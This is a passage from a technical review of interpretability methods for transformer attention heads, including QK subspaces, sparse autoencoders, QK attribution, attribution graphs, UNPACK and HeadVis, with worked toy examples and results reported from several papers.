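In a real head, the property rarely lies along a single coordinate. Lee and colleagues therefore apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has one query direction, one key direction and a strength. The query directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the key directions. Lee and colleagues estimate the property's rank as the number of pieces needed to account for 99% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. If the strengths are 4 and 0.2, for example, the stronger piece accounts for 16 of 16.04,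 or 99.8%, so the estimated rank is 1.

Projecting the queries and keys onto these directions before drawing them gives a map of one chosen property. The method needs no training, but the user has to know what to look for. The result also depends somewhat on the head's coordinates. Changing them preserves the exact rank of ΔC but can alter the strengths and therefore the count at 99%.

### A test with known answers

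Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on an artificial task. Each example had 16 items, each with a label and two hidden properties. Each property was a short list of numbers, all either 1 or −1. Another vector, the selector, shared both properties with one item, and the head had to return that item's label. Because the researchers had built the properties, they knew the correct ranks.

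The method recovered both ranks when the head had enough dimensions for the two properties together. In one head with 16 dimensions, the properties had ranks 3 and 5. Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, which correspond to the corners of a cube. A PCA plot of the recovered directions for the first property showed this cube, with queries and keys at the same corners.

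To check that the head uses these directions, the researchers also took the keys of the target item and another item and swapped the parts that lay in the recovered subspaces. Swapping both properties moved all the attention to the other item. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect, except when the two properties took up nearly all of the head's dimensions, because then even a random swap exchanges almost the entire key.

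When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition and the method no longer recovered the correct ranks. Even with enough dimensions, the heads often treated the numbers within one property as separate features. The method finds directions for a property a person has defined, which isn't necessarily the unit the model uses.

### Categories and boxes in Llama and Qwen

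The researchers then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, two open language models. One experiment used 2,000 prompts that listed items from several categories and then asked about one category. The researchers picked the three heads that most favoured the requested items.

ΔC had rank 1 for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. This is unsurprising if the query for "fruits" is much the same in every prompt, because ΔC is then close to one query multiplied by the difference between two average keys, and a matrix of that form always has rank 1.

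The map of the five directions is more informative. Its first principal component separates queries from keys. Yeh and colleagues close this kind of gap by shifting the keys. In the second and third components, each category's queries line up with its keys. In a map of the keys for 13 categories, related categories such as animals and birds lie near each other.

To test these five directions, Lee and colleagues took two keys, such as those of a fruit and an animal, and swapped their components along the directions. Across 1,000 new prompts, this shifted attention from one item to the other much more than swapping components along five random directions did. Some attention stayed where it was, so the head also uses information outside the tested directions.

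A second experiment concerned statements such as "the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about which box holds the jam. Each of the 3,000 prompts had nine objects in nine boxes. Earlier research had found that models can solve this in at least two ways:

- by order, so that if jam was in the second statement, the model looks for the second box;
- by identity, so that the model looks for the box that goes with jam, wherever it was mentioned.

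To isolate order, the researchers always asked about the same object but varied its place in the list. To isolate identity, they copied the prompts and replaced the object in the question with another, such as a pen. In the heads that attended to the correct box, the order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3 and the identity subspace had rank 9 or 10. Changing either part of the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. Changing random subspaces had almost no effect.

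An ordinary PCA plot of the queries and keys also shows the order of the boxes in its first few components. But it does not show how many directions encode that order, or where the information about identity is.

### Dividing up a score

The directions also let researchers divide an attention score among properties. Lee and colleagues split the query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. Each part contributes its dot product with the key, and the three contributions add up exactly to the score. If the subspaces for order and identity overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever comes first, order in this study.

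For one prompt, they drew the three contributions to each token's score as bars. Identity contributed more than order, perhaps only because its subspace has more dimensions. The bars also showed partial errors, where the order or identity contribution was higher for a wrong box, which could be hard to notice in the final weights. Some of the score remained unexplained, but they do not give an overall percentage.

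Such a percentage would need careful interpretation, because a remainder that is the same for every key has no effect on attention. Here is an invented example with two boxes:

| Box | Order | Identity | Remainder | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| O | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The remainder adds the same amount to both scores, making up 50% of box Z's score and 83% of the other. Box Z gets 98% of the attention because its score is 4 higher, and that difference comes entirely from order and identity.

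### Explaining one attention weight

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, start from a single prompt rather than a chosen property. They take one head and two tokens with a strong attention link, and look for the few directions that cause it and the earlier parts of the model that wrote along those directions. They apply SVD to the QK circuit itself, which picks out one of the many possible ways to split a head's score into products. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already used this approach on GPT-2 small, with an automatic rule for choosing directions that earlier researchers had picked by hand.

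Softmax makes it hard to divide an attention weight among directions. Franco and Crovella's poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, replaces the weight with a simpler quantity, relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Relative attention can be misleading when another token also has a high score. A token with a score of 5 has a relative attention of 5 whether the other two scores are 0 and 0 or 5 and −5, but its attention weight is 0.99 in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

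Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore work with the actual attention weight. They estimate how much each combination of an earlier component and a direction contributes to it. They then remove the largest contributions one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold, typically 1.5 to 2.5 times what each token would get if attention were divided equally. For 20 tokens and a factor of 2.5, the threshold is 0.125. Repeating this for the earlier heads produces a graph of how parts of the model affect one another's attention.

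The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the right answer is "Mary". The new graphs are much smaller than those from the 2025 method:

| Model | Average links, 2025 method | Average links, 2026 method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |

Most links involve only one direction. Removing or strengthening the selected contributions changed how well the models did the task, while doing the same to random contributions had much weaker effects. This is evidence that the links affect the answer as well as the attention weights.

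Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each link, based on texts in which the link was strongly active. The descriptions fitted such texts better than random ones for 63% of the links in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description can pass this test by doing better than chance, even if it is incomplete, and the judge was also a language model.

In GPT-2, a head that copies the correct name attends to it for different reasons depending on the order of the names, which attention weights alone could not have shown. The head responds to a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair" when the correct name comes second, and relies on more general cues about parallel structure when the correct name comes first.

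The graphs are incomplete because the method records a feed-forward layer's contribution to an attention weight but does not trace what caused it. In models with rotary encoding, where the QK circuit varies with distance, Franco and colleagues apply the rotations to the token vectors so that they can use one matrix per head. This gives the exact scores but puts the effect of position in the vectors, so the same word can have different components along a direction at different places in the text.

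## Splitting vectors into features and charting how they interact

Lee and colleagues had to choose the properties before they could divide an attention score among them. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of thousands of features from a model's hidden states. Once it rewrites the hidden states at two positions as lists of features, the attention score between those positions splits into one term for each pair of features.

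### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a hidden vector h into a list of feature strengths z, and then tries to rebuild h from the list. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The function f sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant vector b_dec. During training, the squared error pushes the network to rebuild h accurately, and the λ term pushes it to use few features.

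Suppose that h is (3, 4), that b_dec is zero and that the dictionary has three features: A with direction (1, 0), B with direction (0, 1) and C with direction (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, the loss is:

| Features used | Strengths | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 3 and 4 | 0 | 7 | 0.7000 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5000 |
| C, slightly weaker | 4.95 | 0.0025 | 4.95 | 0.4975 |

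The single feature C scores better than the pair, as intended. But the best strength for C is slightly below the correct value of 5, because the penalty applies to strength as well as to the number of features. A variant called TopK avoids this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on hidden states from Google's Gemma-2 2B. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features, 32 times the number of dimensions in a hidden state, and between 80 and 320 of them were active at a time. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used 16,384 features for GPT-2 and kept 64 active, so a hidden state of 768 numbers became a list of 64 features and their strengths.

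### Feature pages

A point on a map of hidden states gets its meaning from its neighbours. A feature gets a page of its own, which usually contains:

- the passages in which the feature is strongest, with the active tokens highlighted;
- the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, which one finds by multiplying its direction by the unembedding matrix;
- a short label, written by a person or a language model.

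Before sparse autoencoders became common, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) built an early form of such feature pages in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They learned one dictionary for all the layers of BERT. They had no encoder, so they solved a separate optimisation problem for each hidden vector to find its feature strengths. For each feature, they displayed the words with the highest strengths, with the sentences those words came from.

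One of the features Yun and colleagues studied concerned the word "left". At the input, its top examples mixed the past tense of "leave" with phrases such as "left hand" and "left wing". At layer 2 most of the examples were the verb, and at layer 4 all of them were. To check this beyond the top examples, they used the feature's strength at layer 4 to decide whether "left" was a verb in a human-annotated corpus. This gave an F1 score of 96.5, against 96.3 for a version of BERT that they had fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The comparison slightly favours the feature, because its classifier handled only one word.

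A shared dictionary also makes it possible to chart a feature's strength across layers, which a map of points does not show. Yun and colleagues averaged a feature's 1,000 highest strengths at each layer and plotted the averages as a line. Features for word senses tended to peak early. A feature for several adjectives in a row began to appear at layer 4 and became reliable at layer 8. Another feature responded to brackets and numbers in general at layers 4 and 6, but at layer 8 it responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as inches followed by centimetres.

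A feature's top examples can also suggest the wrong label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on "Michael Jordan" but more active on the word "synergy". Anyone who read only its top examples would label it "synergy" and be puzzled to find it active in a question about basketball. Ameisen and colleagues found it easiest to label features in early layers, which respond to particular words, and in late layers, which promote particular words. For features in the middle layers, they also looked at the other features each one connected to. They generally trusted labels written by people more than automatic ones.

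### Maps of a feature dictionary

Unlike a hidden state, a feature's direction doesn't change with the text, so a feature dictionary is a table with one fixed vector per feature, like a word-embedding table. UMAP can turn it into a scatter plot with one point per feature. Anthropic published maps of this kind for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, in which a feature for Alcatraz is near one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

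If the projection is accurate, two nearby features have similar directions, so they add similar vectors to the hidden state. They may still be active in different texts. For example, a feature for "doctor" in English and one for "médecin" in French could have almost the same direction but never be active in the same text. Features that are often active together, such as those for a question mark and the word "why", could also be at right angles. As with word embeddings, readers can check an apparent cluster against the cosine similarities in the full space.

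Another dictionary trained on the same hidden states may contain different features, which comparing the map with the dictionary does not reveal. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 hidden states from different random starting points. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), however, reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same.

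Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the stable features, those that reappear, harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

The unstable features of different dictionaries still lie largely in the same subspace. In three dimensions, for example, the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to each of the three axes, so it would not count as a match for any of them, although the axes together describe it completely. Two dictionaries can divide the same region into different features in this way. A region of a feature map may therefore be more reproducible than the individual points in it. (Curved features, such as the count of characters in a line, pose a related problem, because a dictionary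 of straight directions has to cover the curve with several features.)

### From an attention score to pairs of features

Let x be the hidden state at the query position and y the hidden state at the key position. The autoencoder rewrites them as

x = Σ aᵢ fᵢ + b + e

y = Σ cⱼ fⱼ + b + e′

Here the f's are feature directions, a and c are their strengths at the two positions, b is the autoencoder's constant vector, and e and e′ are the parts of the hidden states that it fails to rebuild. Apart from the division by √d, the attention score is x W_QK yᵀ. Substituting the two sums and multiplying out gives

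Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ cⱼ (fᵢ W_QK fⱼᵀ)

+ Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ W_QK (b + e′)ᵀ

+ Σⱼ cⱼ (b + e) W_QK fⱼᵀ

+ (b + e) W_QK (b + e′)ᵀ

The top line has one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature. The other lines contain the terms that involve the constant vector or an error. With 64 active features at each position, there are 4,096 feature pairs and 260 other terms. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call this decomposition QK attribution. Their chart lists the terms by size, showing each query feature beside its key feature, with links to both features' pages.

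For a small example, take a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary". A head at the final "Mary" attends to "Sue". Suppose that the residual stream has three dimensions, one for each of three features: "Mary", "word after Mary" and "name of an aunt or uncle". The query position has "Mary" at strength 2 and "name of an aunt or uncle" at strength 1, so x = (2, 0, 1). The key position has "word after Mary" at strength 3 and "name of an aunt or uncle" at strength 2, so y = (0, 3, 2). Let W_QK have the rows (0, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The four terms are:

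| Query feature | Key: "word after Mary" | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary" | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

They add up to 5, the same as x W_QK yᵀ. If the real hidden state at "Sue" were (0, 3, 2.5), the score would be 5.5. The chart would show the extra 0.5 as an interaction between "name of an aunt or uncle" and the error at the key, so the reader could see how much of the score the features don't account for.

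Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with two strong interactions and only weak cross terms. A head of rank 1 could not produce it, because each entry in its table is a number for the row multiplied by a number for the column. If the 3 and the 2 are both present, neither of the other entries can be zero.

Some terms, however large, have no effect on attention. A query feature combined with the constant vector b at the key adds roughly the same amount to every key's score, so softmax cancels it. A key feature combined with b at the query does affect attention, because it raises the score of every key with that feature, whatever the query is. Kamath and colleagues found a term of this kind that favoured names in general.

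In real models, QK attribution has to treat the rescaling of the hidden states before attention as a fixed factor. With rotary encoding, the interactions also depend on the distance between the tokens.

### Attribution graphs

A list of interactions explains where a head attends but not how the model uses the information there. An attribution graph connects features across positions and layers, from the input tokens to the predicted token.

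Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a feed-forward layer from that layer's input instead of rebuilding a single vector. In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. The largest set for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. When these features replaced all of the model's feed-forward layers, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident.)

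For a single prompt, the researchers correct the remaining differences by adding the missing part back at every layer. They also hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, though it could compute that output differently.

The graph has four kinds of node: active features at particular positions, input tokens, reconstruction errors and possible output tokens. The weight of an edge is

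edge from s to t = strength of s × effect of one unit of s on the input to t

The edges leading to a feature sum to its input, up to an added constant. If a feature receives edges of 3, 1.5 and −0.5, its input is 4 plus that constant. This works because the researchers hold every nonlinear step between features fixed.

The complete graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The result can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people group similar features by hand. One example prompt names a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and gives the first letter of its acronym, which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different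 contexts, but Ameisen and colleagues merged them into one box because only the word's first letter matters here. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups that their explanations needed. The final diagram therefore depends on which steps the researcher thinks are important.

Researchers test a diagram by reversing the strengths of all the features in a box and checking whether later boxes and the output change as the arrows indicate. In the acronym graph, suppressing the features for a word also weakened the features for saying its initial.

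The results were less exact for the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku solves along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Both results support the idea that the model computes the last digit separately from the approximate size, but the graph did not predict the exact answers.

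The graph treats attention weights as fixed, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the word mainly affects the attention weights.

### Which heads carry an edge

To add the missing explanation, Kamath and colleagues first had to find out which heads carried each edge. For a feature s in one layer and a feature t in the next, they calculate a head loading for every head:

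loading = aₛ × aₜ × (vₛ W_V W_O vₜᵀ) × attention weight

The a's are the strengths of the two features, and the v's are their directions. The bracket measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns s into t. With strengths of 2 and 3 and a bracket of 0.5, a head that gives the earlier position a weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4. A second head with the same OV circuit and a weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.3. The first head has the larger loading, so its QK attribution is the one to read.

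This calculation would be much harder for features that are many layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information has 13 routes through each layer, because it can pass through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream. That gives about 371,000 combinations of routes through five layers and 138 billion through ten, not counting the different positions the information could pass through on the way.

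Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by training an autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge can then pass through several heads in parallel but never in sequence. However, the steps through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so the researchers have to approximate them with gradients, which may be accurate only near the particular prompt. They had also tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors then built up from layer to layer and dominated the graphs.

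A team at Fudan University has since added attention nodes to graphs based on transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate such graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

### "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier attribution graph had a strong edge from "Sally" in the first sentence to the predicted "Sally". The edge shows that the model copied the name, but not how it found the right word to copy.

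Kamath and colleagues used head loadings and QK attributions to divide the process into two steps. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the previous word. The main query-side features represent first names, and the main key-side features represent titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt", and "Sally" acquires features for the name of an aunt or uncle.

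Other heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copy the name. Their QK attributions combine two effects, one favouring names in general and one favouring names of aunts and uncles. This is how an induction head behaves, and the attributions also identify the matching features.

To test the second step, the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where they entered the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings. The rest of the model still received the original hidden state. When they removed the features completely, the model stopped copying the name from the text and predicted common names for aunts instead.

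The test required changes to roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it instead. When the researchers fixed the attention weights of all the other heads, fewer than half as many changes were enough to produce the same effect. A chart for one head could therefore be correct even if removing that head made no difference to the output.

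The analysis leaves out the effect of position. If a text mentioned several aunts, a name would have to attend to the nearest title, and the features described so far do not explain how. The attention heads' roles also apply only to this text, since a head can behave quite differently across many texts.

### A multiple-choice question

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776 as answer A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model answers "B". The earlier graph again showed only that the letter came from the "B" in the list.

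The QK attributions show that the heads attend to that option because its tokens have features for a correct answer. These features interact with the constant vector at the query, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. They also interact with query features that are active when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer, which strengthens this preference.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on the key side at B, either on its own or while adding the features at A or at C. They treat the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of the mechanism.

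The graph only partly explains how the model recognises 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features receive input from features for 1945 as the year the war ended and from features for the end of the war in the question. Beyond that, reconstruction errors hide the connections between positions.

### Similar features, different heads

Head loadings are especially useful when two graphs contain nearly the same features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

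In both cases, features at "banana" fed into the answer, and the differences between them did not explain the outcome. The heads that carried the edges did differ. One group attended more strongly when the two properties matched, and the other when they did not:

| Interaction | Effect on heads for a match | Effect on heads for a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yellow and banana | raises the score | lowers the score |
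| red and banana | lowers the score | raises the score |

Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads moved their attention in the predicted directions and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A graph without head information would show similar inputs leading to opposite answers without showing why.

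### Errors, competition and single prompts

An error node measures how much information is missing but doesn't identify it. Even a small error does not guarantee that the features are right. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional vectors, each from about 20 of 3,200 known features, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three types 7–9%, nearly all of them frequent ones. With equally frequent features, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

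QK attribution explains a key's score but not its attention weight, which also depends on the competing keys. Researchers can also chart the competing keys, including the interactions that lower their scores, but Kamath and colleagues still have to search for the important ones by hand.

Each attribution graph applies to only one prompt. To chart connections that hold for all texts, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied feature directions together, which gives a fixed weight for every pair of features. Many of the largest weights connected features with no apparent relation. With millions of features in one residual stream, two features can have a strong connection by accident and never be active together. Adjusting the weights for how often features are active together made the strongest connections much easier to interpret. But it also moved some very small weights to the top of the list, so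 the adjustment does more than remove accidental connections.

### Labels for a random network

The labels on feature pages can look convincing even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals, then trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of both the trained and randomised models.

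A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers marked tokens in texts, sometimes where the feature was active and sometimes elsewhere. The language model then used the label to judge which markings were correct. In many settings, especially in larger models, labels for the random version scored about as well as those for the trained one. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared.

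The random control network can produce good labels because its weights are fixed, so the same word always starts from the same vector, and traces of the word remain in the later layers. An autoencoder can find a direction for a particular word, and a label such as "the word 'file'" is then correct and easy to score. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained model became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

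A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* makes the same point, saying that all the features they looked at in the random model responded to single tokens, which are the easiest to label. According to the thread, other researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the labelling procedure.

*SAEBench* (2025) compared trained and random versions of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on more kinds of test. The trained model's features had only slightly better labels but did much better on most tests with known answers, such as whether a few features are enough to recognise a given property. The random model did better on one test, which measures how selectively changes to features affect the recognition of a property. *SAEBench* warns that its tests suit comparisons between autoencoders for the same model, because a random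 model has less information to find.

Korznikov and colleagues used a stricter comparison. They kept the trained model and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The restricted autoencoders came close to ordinary ones:

| Test | Restricted | Ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
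| Recognising known properties | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one property without others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These tests barely distinguish a dictionary that could learn freely from one that could not. The result does not show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because the limit of 0.8 still leaves a lot of freedom. A direction can have a component of 0.6 along whatever training finds useful.

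Tests on a particular subject can better separate learned features from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared features with expert annotations of clinical trials. The autoencoder's features detected 58 attributes with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with 19 for a completely random dictionary of the same size and 5 for individual coordinates of the hidden state. The learned features did clearly better, but the random dictionary's 19 matches show that some attributes are easy to match by chance.

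The interventions on "Aunt Sally" and the banana question are better evidence than the labels, because they change what the model does. They support only the few dictionary features in those explanations.

### Tracing a prediction without a dictionary

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces UNPACK, which traces a prediction back to the input without training any features. Its nodes are whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. UNPACK starts with their direct contributions to the logit of the chosen token. It then passes each head's share of the credit back to the positions the head read from, and from there to the earlier components that influenced its queries, keys and values. This repeats until all the credit has reached the input tokens, and the whole procedure takes a single run of the model.

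The test used the sentences about Mary and John, in which John gives something and the model has to name Mary. In GPT-2 small, UNPACK gave the correct name the most credit on 97 of 100 prompts. When it followed only the keys and ignored the queries and values, the figure was 21.

Copying alone could explain the credit for "Mary", since the name is in the text, so the researchers asked which tokens favoured the wrong answer, "John", over "Mary". For comparison, they used prompts with three different names and asked which tokens favoured the last one.

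| Token | Share of credit for its own name |
| --- | --- |
| First "John" | 22.2% |
| Second "John" | 7.3% |
| Name in the same place as the second "John", three different names | 23.9% |

A name normally gets substantial credit for its own prediction, but the second "John" does not. This agrees with earlier experiments, in which the second occurrence caused GPT-2 to suppress the repeated name. The same difference between the two occurrences appeared in all five Pythia models tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

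UNPACK is easier to apply to a new model than an attribution graph, and its paths have no parts hidden by reconstruction error. But it divides credit equally among queries, keys and values by convention, rather than measuring how much each contributes. The paper also tests it on only one task, whose mechanism was already well known.

UNPACK's paths also lack labels for the information they carry. A path can show that a head in layer 8 received information from the second "John" through its values, but not that the information meant "this name has already occurred". Franco and colleagues' method splits a head's QK circuit into directions. It also needs no dictionary, but it does supply descriptions. The descriptions had a median accuracy of 0.70 for GPT-2 small, 0.65 for Pythia-160M and 0.60 for Gemma-2 2B, compared with 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features in an earlier evaluation.

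## Examining one attention head across many texts

Attribution graphs and UNPACK's paths describe what an attention head does in one prompt, but a name for the head based on one prompt or task is often wrong for other texts.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that performs two unrelated tasks. It copies digits from earlier in the text, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8" when the text reaches "Image 5/". It also helps to predict the random-looking letters and digits at the end of web links. The researchers wrote test texts for each task and switched off the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Switching off this head harmed the predictions most in both sets of texts, so testing only one set would have revealed only one of its tasks.

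*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that switching off a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once, so the experiment shows that the head matters but doesn't identify what it does.

### How HeadVis works

HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues at Anthropic released in May 2026, collects a head's behaviour over a large sample of ordinary text. They tried it on heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku. A typical session goes like this:

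1. The user picks a head from a scatter plot that has one point per head. The axes can show the head's layer or any of several scores.
2. HeadVis displays passages from the sample, sorted by how strongly the head attends to anything in them. The colour of each token shows its largest attention weight, and hovering over it shows where that attention goes.
3. PCA plots show the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where its output is longest.
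4. For any pair of tokens, HeadVis can split the attention score into pairs of features, as in Kamath and colleagues' QK attribution. It can split what the head writes in the same way.

One of the scores in step 1 is the induction score, the average attention weight from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. For example, a head whose weights for three repeated tokens are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has an induction score of 0.6.

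The output in step 3 is what one attended token contributes to the residual stream. Luger and colleagues say HeadVis is most similar to the shared map of queries and keys by Yeh and colleagues. HeadVis plots queries and keys separately, so the user doesn't have to interpret the distance between them, and it also shows what the head writes to the residual stream. But a behaviour with short output vectors may not appear in the plots.

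### Which parts are open

The public release includes the program that displays the data, but users must generate the data for their own models. Luger and colleagues provide two unfinished programs for this, with detailed comments, and suggest using a coding assistant to complete them. They do not maintain the code. Splitting attention scores into features also requires a feature dictionary for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder.

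The release lacks two functions that Anthropic's researchers relied on. One shows a head's attention on a sentence the user types in, and the other ranks all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. The code specifies how to connect a program that handles typed sentences, but users have to write that program. Anthropic's online demonstrations cover every head of Gemma 3 1B and some heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with stored feature analyses for a few examples.

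The largest use outside Anthropic is the online collection of heads that Neuronpedia built with Anthropic and that Lin and Chanin announced. In their example, sorting the 192 heads of a small Qwen model by induction score leads to a head that follows the repeated name of a beetle, *Glenea anticepunctata*. At each token of the name, the head attends to the token that followed that token in the name's previous occurrence. Neuronpedia's page for Llama 3.3 70B offers four scores for finding heads: induction, attention to the previous token, attention to the same token, and entropy (how evenly a head spreads its attention). None of these scores measures matches in meaning or sound.

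By October 2026, no independent test of HeadVis seems to have appeared. The evidence for its usefulness comes mainly from four heads that Anthropic's researchers chose themselves.

### A head that matches rhymes

The easiest of the four is an induction head. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in the early layers mostly copy literally, while those in the middle layers also copy from looser matches. Luger and colleagues found heads that match words with their translations, words with their opposites, the first item of one list with the first item of another, and "aunt" with "uncle".

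They examined a head that matches rhymes. In one of its strongest examples, a poem, both tokens of "gleam" attend to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" had not occurred before, so this can't be literal induction, and the induction score would not count it. The researchers came across the head anyway because it also does some literal induction. Splitting the attention score and the output into features gave a clear comparison:

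| | Literal induction | Rhyme head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query feature | the current token is X | an "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key feature | the token after X | a line break after an "ee" sound |
| What the head copies | the attended token | the attended token, here a line break |

Only the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, matches loosely. The OV circuit copies the attended token, as in any induction head, so the head makes a line break more likely after "gleam" because there was one after "dream".

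### Three behaviours in one head

An early-layer head in the same model had already appeared in Anthropic's work on line breaks, where it helps to compute the width of a line. In HeadVis it turned out to have three behaviours:

- The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- It splits long words in a similar way, and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
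- At a line break, the head attends to an earlier line break. This is the behaviour that the researchers already knew.

Tokens that look different can still have similar vectors, so the head might not distinguish between the three behaviours. To check, Luger and colleagues coloured the points in the PCA plots by simple rules about the tokens, such as one colour for any three-digit number directly after a "1". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. Because the rules did not depend on the plots, the match between colours and clusters is good evidence that the head treats the three cases differently.

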